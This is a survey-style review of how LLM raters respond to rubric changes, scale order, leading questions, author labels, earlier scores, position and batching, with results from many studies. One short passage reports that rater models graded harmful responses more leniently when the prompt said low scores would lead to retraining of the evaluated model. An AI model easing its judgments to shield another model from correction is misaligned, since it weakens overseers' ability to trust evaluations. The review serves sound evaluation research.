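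Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. It reached a balanced accuracy of 80 to 88 percent, where guessing would give 50. A classifier can beat guessing even if Qwen does take the answer into account, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, it can learn that small models seldom state an exact dose, and then predict a no whenever a criterion demands one.

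### Stronger models and a changed policy

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on stronger models in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They tested 13 raters, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on whether a message was safe under a written policy. Most of the messages were user requests rather than generated text, but the pattern was similar for models' replies.

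Raters that received no policy were about as accurate as raters that received the standard one (a difference of around 0.02). This matches the result for GPT-4 Turbo and has the same two explanations. The researchers could tell them apart because they also wrote policies that departed from the usual idea of safety. Under one, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about a sensitive subject was unsafe, so a request for self-harm support services had to be rated unsafe. On messages in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, more than 15 percent of verdicts should have changed, but on average about 5 percent did.

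The raters could follow an odd rule when it did not conflict with their training. Under a policy that made only ball sports unsafe, most of them classified every sports message correctly. The Claude models and a small model, Tiny Aya, still misclassified 15 to 45 percent of the messages that were dangerous in the ordinary sense but unrelated to sport. Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", and removing every mention of safety, more than doubled the share of verdicts that changed under the two unusual policies. The definitions of the categories stayed the same, so the raters had evidently been able to understand them, but the usual meaning of "unsafe" seems to have influenced their verdicts.

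Companies train models heavily on safety, so a definition in the prompt probably changes how these raters judge safety less than it would change how they judge coherence or naturalness. Raters that adapted well to one unusual policy tended to adapt well to the other, but were not consistently the most accurate under the standard policy. This is likely to matter for any criterion, because a team that chooses a rater by its agreement with people may not get one that follows the team's own definitions.

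A model also has to fall back on its own standard where a rubric leaves a question open. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives the example of two travel plans that each pass some criteria and fail others, with no rule about which criteria matter more. Raters still pick a winner. In 577 cases, the pick had no support from the rubric but stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. All 577 picks went to the response that passed more criteria, although the researchers had ruled out deciding by majority. Better reasoning cannot solve this, because the prompt lacks the information needed to decide.

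### Whether 1 or 5 is best

Unlike the changes described so far, some changes to the scale keep the meaning of a good score, so the verdicts should stay the same. The simplest is to make 1 the best score and 5 the worst. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven raters and converted each reversed score s back with 6 − s. A model that follows the descriptions would give the café sentence, which has one error, a 4 on the usual scale and a 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 4.

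Like Bellibatlu and colleagues, they ran the unchanged prompt twice to allow for ordinary variation between runs. The effect of reversal is the drop from the first column of the table to the second. The figures are for the coherence, consistency and relevance of news summaries.

| Rater model | Same score, usual scale twice | Same score, usual and reversed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
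| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78% | 71% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

Gemma repeated its scores almost perfectly until the scale was reversed, whereas most of GPT-5.4's disagreement was present before the reversal. The reversal therefore affected Gemma more, although the two look equally robust in the second column. Across five collections of texts, reversing the scale lowered agreement by more than two points in 30 of 35 combinations of rater and collection. GPT-5.4's agreement did not drop on one collection, where it judged the correctness of answers, but fell by 15 points on another that used a ten-point scale.

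Six of the seven raters had their smallest drop when they checked whether a summary was consistent with its article. The exception was GPT-5.4, for which consistency was the most affected criterion. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a criterion is steadier when the model can check it against something outside the text.

### Labels, lists and marked examples

A prompt that makes 5 the best score can list the score descriptions from 1 to 5, from 5 to 1 or in random order. A prompt can also label the scores A to E or i to v. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested each option on 2,780 responses in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* and compared the scores with those from the usual list of digits from 1 to 5. The table shows the flip rates for three of their five raters.

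| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 24.2% | 46.2% |
| Descriptions in random order | 22.6% | 30.9% | 34.9% |
| Letter grades | 18.2% | 19.9% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.0% |
| Added reference marked 5 | 45.5% | 39.0% | 36.5% |

Li and colleagues did not report how often the scores changed when the prompt stayed the same. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini changed about 6 percent of its scores when it repeated its ratings of responses from the same benchmark, so chance probably explains only part of GPT-4o's changes. Most of these changes were of a single point. As with paraphrased instructions, the correlation with human ratings barely changed. For GPT-4o, it was 0.567 with the ordinary list and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the other orders and labels.

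Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as a descending list or letter grades, because some raised agreement with people. The gains were small and depended on the rater. Roman numerals helped GPT-4o slightly but generally made DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models worse, so these formats are worth testing on each rater rather than adopting as a general rule.

The reference marked 5 caused the most flips for GPT-4o, but many of those flips were improvements. Among references marked 1 to 5, those marked 5 consistently gave some of the highest correlations with human scores. With references marked 1 to 4, several models gave scores closer to the reference's mark. The researchers had first noticed this kind of influence when they added one example of a 4-point answer to a prompt for rating a financial assistant and the scores of unrelated answers shifted. The flip rates in the last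 row also include the effect of seeing a good answer, because the ordinary prompt had no reference.

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters prefer certain positions in a list of score descriptions, which resembles a multiple-choice question. They showed each text with ten orderings of a five-point rubric, arranged so that every score appeared twice in every position. A rater with no preference would choose each position 20 percent of the time. For news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8 percent of the time and the last 16.8 percent, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was almost even. Since the models received identical prompts, the preference comes from the model rather than the layout.

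Telling the raters to ignore the order had almost no effect on the preference. Giving them two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Changing the number of points did not remove it either. For most raters, the preference was strongest on scales of two or nine points and weakest on scales of three or five.

When a prompt asks for several scores at once, each score can also depend on the order of the criteria and on which other criteria are listed. Xu and colleagues reordered the criteria and found that a criterion's position affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between a criterion's best and worst position averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points, depending on the rater and the texts. In the most extreme case, Qwen3.5 9B's average score for one criterion on news summaries differed by 0.80 points between positions. *Mitigating Rubric Interference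 in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the verdict on one item shifts with the items that the model judges alongside it, even though the response stays the same.

### Why the wrong changes move the score

These results seem to contradict each other. Reversing the order of a list, an irrelevant change, altered almost a quarter of GPT-4o's scores, but rewriting a safety policy changed few of the many verdicts it should have. If a rater follows the rubric closely, its scores should change with the policy and not with the order of the list. Even if it ignores the rubric, the order should not affect its scores.

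These results don't contradict each other if the rubric is one of several influences on the score, along with the quality of the text, the usual meaning of labels such as "5" and "unsafe", and the position of each option. A verdict changes when the combined influence crosses the boundary between two verdicts. Whether a change to the prompt causes this depends on how large its effect is and how close the text already was to the boundary.

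An invented calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a rater answers yes with probability

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x is the sum of all the influences. It answers yes when x is above 0. For a message that the model strongly associates with danger, x might be −3 for the question "is this safe?", which makes the probability of yes 5 percent. A new policy that permits the message adds 2, so x becomes −1 and the probability rises to 27 percent. The verdict is still no. For a borderline message, x might be 0.2. Reordering the options subtracts 0.4, the probability falls from 55 to 45 percent, and the verdict flips. The policy had five times as much influence as the order of the options, but only the order changed a verdict.

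This is an interpretation, but several findings fit it. Changing the labels to "1" and "2" removed the association with danger, and the written policy then had more effect. The changes in Li and colleagues' experiment were mostly between neighbouring scores, as one would expect of texts near a boundary. The interpretation also implies that a rater can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Before relying on a rubric, a team should test one change that ought to alter the scores and one that ought not to, and compare both with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt.

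### Averaging over orders and directions

If a rater prefers the last option, showing each score in every position should cancel the preference. Xu and colleagues compared their ten balanced orderings with ten random ones and with ten repetitions of the usual order. Balanced ordering gave a clearly higher correlation with human ratings than repetition in 8 of 12 comparisons. The gains were as large as 0.083 and occurred mainly for raters with a strong preference. Balanced ordering was hardly ever better than random ordering. Three balanced orderings gave 70 percent of the gain and five gave 87 percent, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8 percent.

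Averaging over different orders instead of using a fixed one also changed which of four responses to the same prompt scored highest, on 15 to 41 percent of prompts. Ties probably account for some of these changes. A rater that repeats the same whole number ten times often gives two responses equal scores, and averaging over different orders separates them.

Kim and colleagues proposed averaging the score from the usual scale with the converted score from the reversed scale. Correlation with human ratings rose in 13 of 14 comparisons, by at most 0.040. But averaging any two scores usually works better than using one. The researchers therefore compared the mixed pair, with one score from each scale, against two scores from the usual scale and against two from the reversed scale. The mixed pair did not clearly beat both in any of 20 settings. For Gemma 4 on one collection, it was 2.8 points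 more accurate than two usual scores but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed ones, so most of the benefit there came from using the reversed scale rather than from mixing directions.

Averaging several scores can reduce the influence of order and direction, but if the model replaces the given definition with its own standard every time, the average will reflect that standard too.

### Locking the rubric

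Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tried to control more directly how the rater uses the definitions, with a method called RULERS. First, a model turns the rubric into a checklist with rules about evidence. The program uses this checklist unchanged for every text. The rater marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites evidence that the program checks against the text. For the café sentence, a checklist with one item per fact would give four 2s and a 0, which is 8 out of 10 points. On a scale from 1 to 5, that becomes 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, which rounds to 4.

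The last stage adjusts the scores to the way people use the scale. RULERS uses 200 texts with human scores to learn how to combine the checklist results into one number. It then matches the distribution of these numbers to that of the human scores, so a text at the 70th percentile of the model's scores receives the human score at the 70th percentile. This makes 5s rare in the adjusted scores if people rarely give them.

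Hong and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes a two-point miss four times as heavily as a one-point miss. They also applied the final adjustment to scores that GPT-4o mini gave directly, to measure the effect of the adjustment alone.

| Texts | Direct score | Direct score, adjusted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
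| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Sentences written from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

The adjustment alone accounts for about a third of the gain on the essays and a little over half on the generated texts. The checklist and the evidence seem to contribute the rest, though the advantage on summaries did not hold in every test. With 100 human-scored examples instead of 200, RULERS did worse on summaries than the adjusted direct scores, at 0.339 against 0.374. With two Llama models as raters, a simpler checklist method called CheckEval also beat RULERS on summaries. Removing any one stage lowered agreement on all four collections, but most of these drops were within the margin of error.

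Agreement stayed fairly steady when Hong and colleagues reordered or paraphrased the rubric without changing its meaning. They did not test whether RULERS follows a criterion that has been turned into its opposite. That test matters because the final adjustment fits the scores to ratings that people gave under the original rubric. A team that redefines a criterion has to build a new checklist and collect new human scores, or the adjustment will keep pulling the results towards the old definition.

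## Do leading questions and claims about the author move the score?

A prompt for the café sentence could ask "How natural is this sentence?" or "Don't you agree that this sentence is natural?" It could also say that a language model wrote the sentence, or that an earlier reviewer gave it a 2. None of this changes the sentence or the meaning of "natural". When the presentation of a question changes people's judgments but its content stays the same, psychologists call the effect framing. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people were much more likely to choose a policy described as saving 200 of 600 lives than the same policy described as letting 400 people die.

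Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, warned that framing could also distort human ratings of generated text. Suppose researchers ask "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" and A comes from their own system. The question presupposes that A is more fluent. A neutral version would ask how the two compare. Raters may also guess which answer the researchers want. In an earlier experiment the paper cites, people who knew which system the interviewer had built tended to say they preferred it, even when it was worse. Examples in the instructions can similarly bias raters if they resemble one system's output.

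The examples about text are invented, so the paper shows how bias could arise but not how large it is. Schoch and colleagues also checked a random sample of papers from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that used human raters, only 8 gave the exact wording of their questions. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites another count of 35 percent. For most of these human ratings, readers can't check whether the question was leading.

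### Questions that suggest an answer

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models opposite questions about the same text, such as whether a sentence was grammatically correct and whether it was incorrect. A consistent rater would answer yes to one and no to the other. The table shows how often six of the models gave contradictory answers.

| Rater model | Grammar | Truth of an answer | Toxicity |
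|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 6.2% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.9% | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% | 15.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6% | 23.7% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.6% | 59.4% | 34.2% |

Of these criteria, grammar is the closest to text quality, and the larger models rarely contradicted themselves on it. Even Qwen 2.5 7B contradicted itself on only 6.1 percent of sentences, so its poor results in Bagaria and colleagues' reversal test probably came from the medical criteria or the way they were reversed, rather than from a general problem with negation. These rates include any variation between runs, which Hwang and colleagues limited by setting the temperature to 0 where a model allowed it.

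The Llama models answered yes slightly more often than the average of the 14 raters, and OpenAI's models slightly less often, with differences of at most 2.4 percentage points. These differences are relative to that average, so they don't show whether models in general lean towards yes or no.

People tend to answer yes, an effect that survey researchers call acquiescence and put at around 10 percent. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for it in five models, using questions about legal texts. The neutral version offered two options, such as whether a clause was valid or void. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was valid. This table, calculated from Braun's counts for 3,394 English questions, shows how often the answer amounted to the first option, such as "valid".

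| Rater model | Neutral | "Is it valid?" | "Do you agree?" | "Don't you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 47% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 42% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 80% | 47% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 49% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 75% | 41% |

Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The last column does not fit this well. Someone who thinks a clause is valid should answer no to "Do you disagree?", so GPT-4o should have said no 63 percent of the time to match its neutral answers. It said no only 43 percent of the time, and the other four models also said no too rarely to match theirs. The counts show that yes/no questions changed many verdicts, but not that the models favour one word. *The yes-no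 bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) makes a related argument about moral dilemmas.

The clearest test of a leading question compares "Do you agree?" with "Don't you agree?" In English, every model answered yes more often to the leading version, by 4 to 8 percentage points. In German, four of the five models answered yes less often to it, and in Polish, four of the five answered yes more often. A yes to "Don't you agree?" can be ambiguous, which may explain part of the difference between languages.

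Braun's models were classifying legal texts, so the size of these effects may not carry over to ratings of naturalness or coherence. The closest parallel to asking how much more fluent A is comes from arithmetic. In *More or Less Wrong* (2025), models comparing simple quantities erred in a predictable direction when the question contained the word "more" or "less". *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models on questions that mentioned either the right answer or a wrong one, and found that a model could have high average accuracy but almost no consistency across the different framings.

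### Opinions with an author's name

The largest experiment on named authors concerns opinions. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large each wrote 50 short statements per topic on 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates and the war in Ukraine. The four models then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements from 0 to 1 and briefly explained the rating.

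Each of the four models rated 4,800 statements under ten prompts that differed in what they said about the author, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One prompt named no author. The others attributed the statement to a person, a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models by name.

With the author hidden, average agreement was above 90 percent for every pairing of rater and writer. The table shows the change in percentage points when the prompt named an author.

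| Rater model | "An LLM", all topics | "A person from China", politics and international relations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −0.53 | −24.43 |
| Grok 2 | −0.34 | −14.22 |
| Mistral Large | −0.85 | −4.51 |
| o3-mini | +0.60 | −2.64 |

Mistral's drop of 4.51 points was not statistically significant. Across all topics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.18 points when it was told the author was Chinese. Agreement among the models fell mainly for certain combinations of author and topic, although Germani and Spitale write that it "breaks down" once a source is named. Telling the models only that a language model had written the statement changed average agreement by less than one point.

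The models' explanations suggest why some combinations of statement and author changed the score so much. DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 0.85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 gave a proposal for universal public healthcare 0.95 from "a person" and 0 from "a person from the USA", because it did not match the American system. Germani and Spitale infer that the models judged each statement from the viewpoint they attributed to its author. DeepSeek also agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when the author was supposedly Chinese, which a general bias against Chinese authors would not explain.

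The prompt for these ratings asked for agreement, and a rater could disagree with a well-written statement, so the ratings do not show that a summary would lose marks for coherence if its author were Chinese. But opinions can also affect ratings of quality. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found that raters' own beliefs inflated their ratings of persuasion, and confirmed the problem in judging essays and debates. If an author's name changes how far a model agrees with an essay, it could therefore also change the essay's score for quality.

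### Stories, blog posts and summaries with an author's name

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) provides more direct evidence on quality. In this experiment, 556 people and 13 models judged passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in many styles, alongside versions by GPT-4. Some evaluators saw no author label, some saw the right one and some saw the wrong one. Both people and models favoured passages labelled as human, and the models did so more strongly. Evaluators praised a feature under one label and criticized the same feature under the other.

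Naming a particular model as the author can also change a rater's preferences. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chose among blog posts they had written. Gemini preferred its own posts 45.3 percent of the time without labels, but only 11.3 percent of the time when the posts were labeled correctly. The "Claude" label raised preference instead, and Gemini's highest preference, 60.7 percent, was for ChatGPT's posts labeled as Claude's.

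A preference for its own name cannot explain why Gemini lowered its scores for its own posts. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that real model names also carry reputations, so a rater may favour "Claude" because of what it has learned about Claude. The paper also cites work in which raters ranked the labels in the order expert, human, language model and unknown.

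In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tried to separate the effect of the label from that of the text by giving five small models pairs of summaries with the same content. One label said that a language model had written the summary, and the other named an older kind of program that copies sentences from the source. With an ordinary prompt, all the movement in verdicts went towards the summary that the researchers expected to benefit from its label. When they swapped the labels, almost none of the movement went towards the summary they expected to benefit. If the models had simply preferred one label, their verdicts would have moved with that label to the other summary. The measure is a share of the movement, so it would be at its maximum even if only one verdict in a thousand had changed.

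Tapwal and colleagues' results on revised verdicts are easier to interpret. The raters first compared summaries under false labels, then learned the true ones and changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts. When the raters instead had to write notes with quotations for each criterion and score the summaries from those notes alone, they changed between 5 and 22 percent. This procedure also led them to call most pairs a tie, which was correct for summaries with the same content but left fewer preferences that could change when the labels did. Tapwal and colleagues report no margins of error for these results.

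### A score from an earlier round

Some companies have a model revise a text until it passes, and the previous score can remain in the next rating prompt. This risks anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand pulls a judgment towards it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this by having eight models rate 20 fixed texts, including summaries and creative writing. The scale ran from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt included an attempt number, a note that the text was a revision, and an earlier score drawn at random from below the pass mark. The table compares the results with those from a prompt without this history.

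| Rater model | Change in mean score | Change in share passing, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in the mean score was distinguishable from zero for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Scores fell by about a third of a point for summaries and factual answers, by 0.28 for creative writing, and by only 0.05 for code reviews. All the earlier scores were low, so the experiment does not show whether a high one would raise the new score. It also does not separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the rest of the history. On one creative text, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt included only a statement that the text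 was a revision, and to 4.36 when it included the full history.

For that text, earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had almost the same effect. In both cases, GPT-4.1 went from being very likely to give a 5 to being almost certain to give a 4. For one of the summaries, though, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on this summary. GPT-4.1 gave it an average score of 4.25 without any history and 3.82 with the history. A warning to disregard earlier scores raised these averages to 4.50 and 4.04. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but the gap between the two averages did not shrink. Asking for a step-by-step analysis widened the gap from 0.43 to 0.63.

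The warning worked better on a different task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. A wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent on messages that an older model had classified correctly. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4 percent whether or not the wrong label was present. Because GPT-4.1 was choosing a category rather than scoring a text, this result is weaker evidence about ratings than the one from the summary.

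It can be reasonable for a rater to use an earlier score. The scores in the experiment were random, but the prompt presented them as real, and texts with low scores usually do have faults. However, the new score is then no longer independent of the first, so a team that averages the two will partly count the first score twice.

Earlier verdicts on other items may also move the score. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 11 models yes/no questions about code, online comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after a series of verdicts that were mostly yes or mostly no. Temkit concludes that new verdicts drift towards the earlier ones, and that a mostly negative history has about 1.6 times the effect of a positive one. Five earlier verdicts had the same effect as fifty. The direction of the drift is less certain than Temkit's conclusion suggests, because the paper defines a positive score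 as drift towards the history but reports a negative average, −0.052. The effect was about twice as large for items on which the model had already wavered in a new conversation, as one would expect if small influences mostly change borderline verdicts.

### Instructions to be strict or lenient

Someone who tells a rater to be strict wants lower scores, so a drop is not itself a problem. If all the scores fall equally, a team can adjust its pass mark. But "strict" doesn't specify which faults should lose more marks. One model might deduct marks for omissions and another for clumsy style, so their rankings would change in different ways. A rubric that states how many marks to deduct for each error leaves less room for such differences.

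A prompt can also make a rater more lenient without asking it to be. In *Context Over Content*, three models judged 1,520 fixed responses, which ranged from safe to openly harmful. The models were more lenient when the prompt mentioned what low scores would mean for the model under evaluation, such as retraining. This result does not show how much a plain instruction to be strict or lenient would change a score for coherence.

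### What hiding the author and neutral questions can fix

Leaving the author's name and earlier scores out of the prompt keeps them from influencing the new score. This is safer than including them and asking the model to ignore them. It does not help if the text itself reveals its author, or if the model gives higher scores to writing in its own style even when no author is named. If the criterion involves the author, as when a story has to sound like the work of a ten-year-old, the prompt should give the same information about every candidate text.

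A neutral question avoids suggesting an answer, but it still has to list the options in some order. Asking the question in opposite ways can show how much the wording matters. The paper on yes/no bias in moral dilemmas describes the probability of a verdict as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ can be read as the model's leaning apart from the wording, and m as how far the wording shifts that leaning. A smaller s moves the probability closer to 0 or 100 percent. If m and s are both 1 for the verdict "natural", and θ is 0.5 for the café sentence, the probability is 82 percent when the wording favours the verdict and 38 percent when it opposes it, so the verdict changes. With a much stronger leaning, it would stay the same. A team could have a human read the texts whose verdicts change, but this check misses texts that the model gets wrong under both wordings.

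The same check works for numbers in the prompt. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which a model is given either a percentage or its opposite and then rates something. A rater told that the café sentence includes 80 percent of the facts should give it the same score as one told that it leaves out 20 percent.

Asking the model a neutral question does not remove bias from the human ratings used for comparison. If people answered a leading question that favoured one system, a model given a neutral question may disagree with them because it avoided their bias. This disagreement would lower the correlation just as a model error would, and nobody could tell the two apart without the original question.

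## Does a text score differently when it is rated alongside others?

So far, the café sentence has been the only text to rate in its prompt. A team with two versions of it could instead show the rater model both and ask which is better. A team with 500 sentences could put 25 in each prompt and ask for 25 scores. In both layouts, the model reads other candidate texts before it answers, so its judgment of one text can depend on the others and on each text's position in the prompt.

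### One text, two texts or many

When a model rates one text per prompt, the scores are independent but can be too similar to be useful. Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024) found in *CS4* that GPT-3.5-Turbo, now outdated, often gave machine-written stories the highest possible score. So for each writing task, they picked one story as a baseline and had the model score every other story alongside it, in random order.

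A model asked to pick the better of two texts has to choose one, even if it gives them almost equal scores when rating them separately. In Yagubyan's experiment, the separate scores differed by an average of 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet both models usually favoured one response clearly when asked to compare them. Comparisons are also easier to distort than separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that distracting features in a response flipped about 35 percent of preferences between two responses, but only 9 percent of absolute scores.

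Comparing every pair takes many prompts, since 25 texts form 300 pairs. Batched rating gives each of the 25 texts its own score with one prompt.

### Which text comes first

Position bias is a preference for a text because of its place in the prompt. To measure it, researchers show a rater the same two texts in both orders. A rater that picks the first text both times is choosing by position, because a different text comes first each time. Xu and colleagues found that raters can also prefer certain positions in a list of score descriptions.

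Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, compared pairs of summaries of 200 recent science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won about 74 percent of the comparisons, but that share fell to 57 percent when the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. They then put the article either before or after the two summaries and allowed no ties. The table shows how often each rater chose the same position twice.

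| Rater model | Article first: first summary twice | Article first: second summary twice | Article last: first summary twice | Article last: second summary twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

Swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24 and 53 percent of the verdicts. In seven of the eight settings, the model favoured the summary next to the article. Moving the article to the end switched DeepSeek's preference from the first summary to the second, so describing a model as biased towards the first or last text makes little sense without describing the prompt.

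Some studies, including *Reliability without Validity* (2026), report only the net lean, which is how far the first text's share of wins is from one half. That paper gives a lean of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. A model with a low net lean can still change its verdict often when the order of the texts is swapped. With the article last, 24 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts flipped, but its net lean was only 0.005 because it chose the first position in both orders almost as often as it chose the second in both.

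The lean toward one position also varies with the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a net lean of 0.041 in *Reliability without Validity*, but it strongly prefers the second text in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries. Of the 908 comparisons that *BayesJudge* counts as biased, Haiku chose whichever text came second both times in 794, and whichever came first both times in one.

Recent models still change some verdicts when the order of the two texts is swapped. In two small experiments in *mimeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5 kept its verdict after a swap in 54 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the question, and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro in 54 to 79 percent. Both models could call a tie, so a verdict could also change to or from a tie. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports an average swap error of 31.4 percent for eight raters that compared chatbot answers containing advertisements. The best rater's error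 was 24.4 percent.

Raters most often change their verdict when the order of two texts is swapped if the texts are about equally good. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found this after sorting pairs of texts by the gap between their human scores. The raters that kept their verdicts most often were not reliably the ones whose rankings best matched human rankings, so consistency is a poor basis for choosing a rater.

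### Swapping the order

The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, once in each order, and count it as a tie unless the same text wins both times. This doubles the number of comparisons and can leave few winners. In *WARP* (2026), 46 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons ended as ties under this rule. The remaining winners were more dependable, since raters from five companies agreed on the winner 85 to 100 percent of the time when they picked one.

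Letting the rater itself declare a tie did not work reliably on its own. Zarei and colleagues counted a tie in one order and a winner in the other as a disagreement, and by this count the option increased disagreement in six of eight settings. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, yet when the article came first, its disagreement rose from 53 to 70 percent once the option was added.

The option did help when the rater judged one criterion at a time and wrote an analysis of the summaries before comparing them. Adding both the option and the analysis cut disagreement by 44 to 65 percent compared with judging each criterion without either. Most of the new consistency came from ties. The raters called 51 to 67 percent of pairs equal in both orders and picked the same winner in both orders for only 9 to 29 percent. Disagreement remained highest for informativeness, with a median of 42.7 percent,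 compared with 4.0 percent for fluency. Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings, so it is not known whether people would also call those pairs equal.

### Many texts in one prompt

The main argument for rating texts in batches is cost. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, calculate that labelling 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 prompts if each prompt asks for one label, but only 4,000 if each prompt covers 25 texts and all four variables. They tested eight models on 3,962 tweets that people had labelled. Six lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with batches of up to 100 tweets, and batching cut token costs by more than 80 percent.

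Rating texts together can change many individual decisions even when accuracy stays the same. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had two models decide which scientific papers belonged in each of five literature reviews. Putting 20 papers in each prompt instead of one changed 5.6 to 26.7 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions, depending on the review, and 1.3 to 14.0 percent of GPT-5-mini's. In one review, batching corrected Llama's decision on 29 papers and made it wrong on 85, but its score still improved on a measure that gives most weight to finding relevant papers.

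Llama accepted more papers when they were rated in batches in the four reviews where few papers belonged, and far fewer in the one review where about half did. Batching may therefore move its share of acceptances towards the middle, but this is a hypothesis because only one review showed the decrease.

### The same answer in three batches

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how often the batch changes a decision and traced the sources of those changes. It used 2,000 items for each of three tasks: judging the harmfulness of social-media comments, grading students' short science answers, and predicting a customer's star rating from their review. All the texts were written by people, but the grading task closely resembles rating generated text for correctness against a reference.

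The researchers first gave each item its own prompt. They then shuffled all 2,000 items into random batches of 25, and did so three times. They converted the scores into yes/no decisions, such as whether an answer was fully correct.

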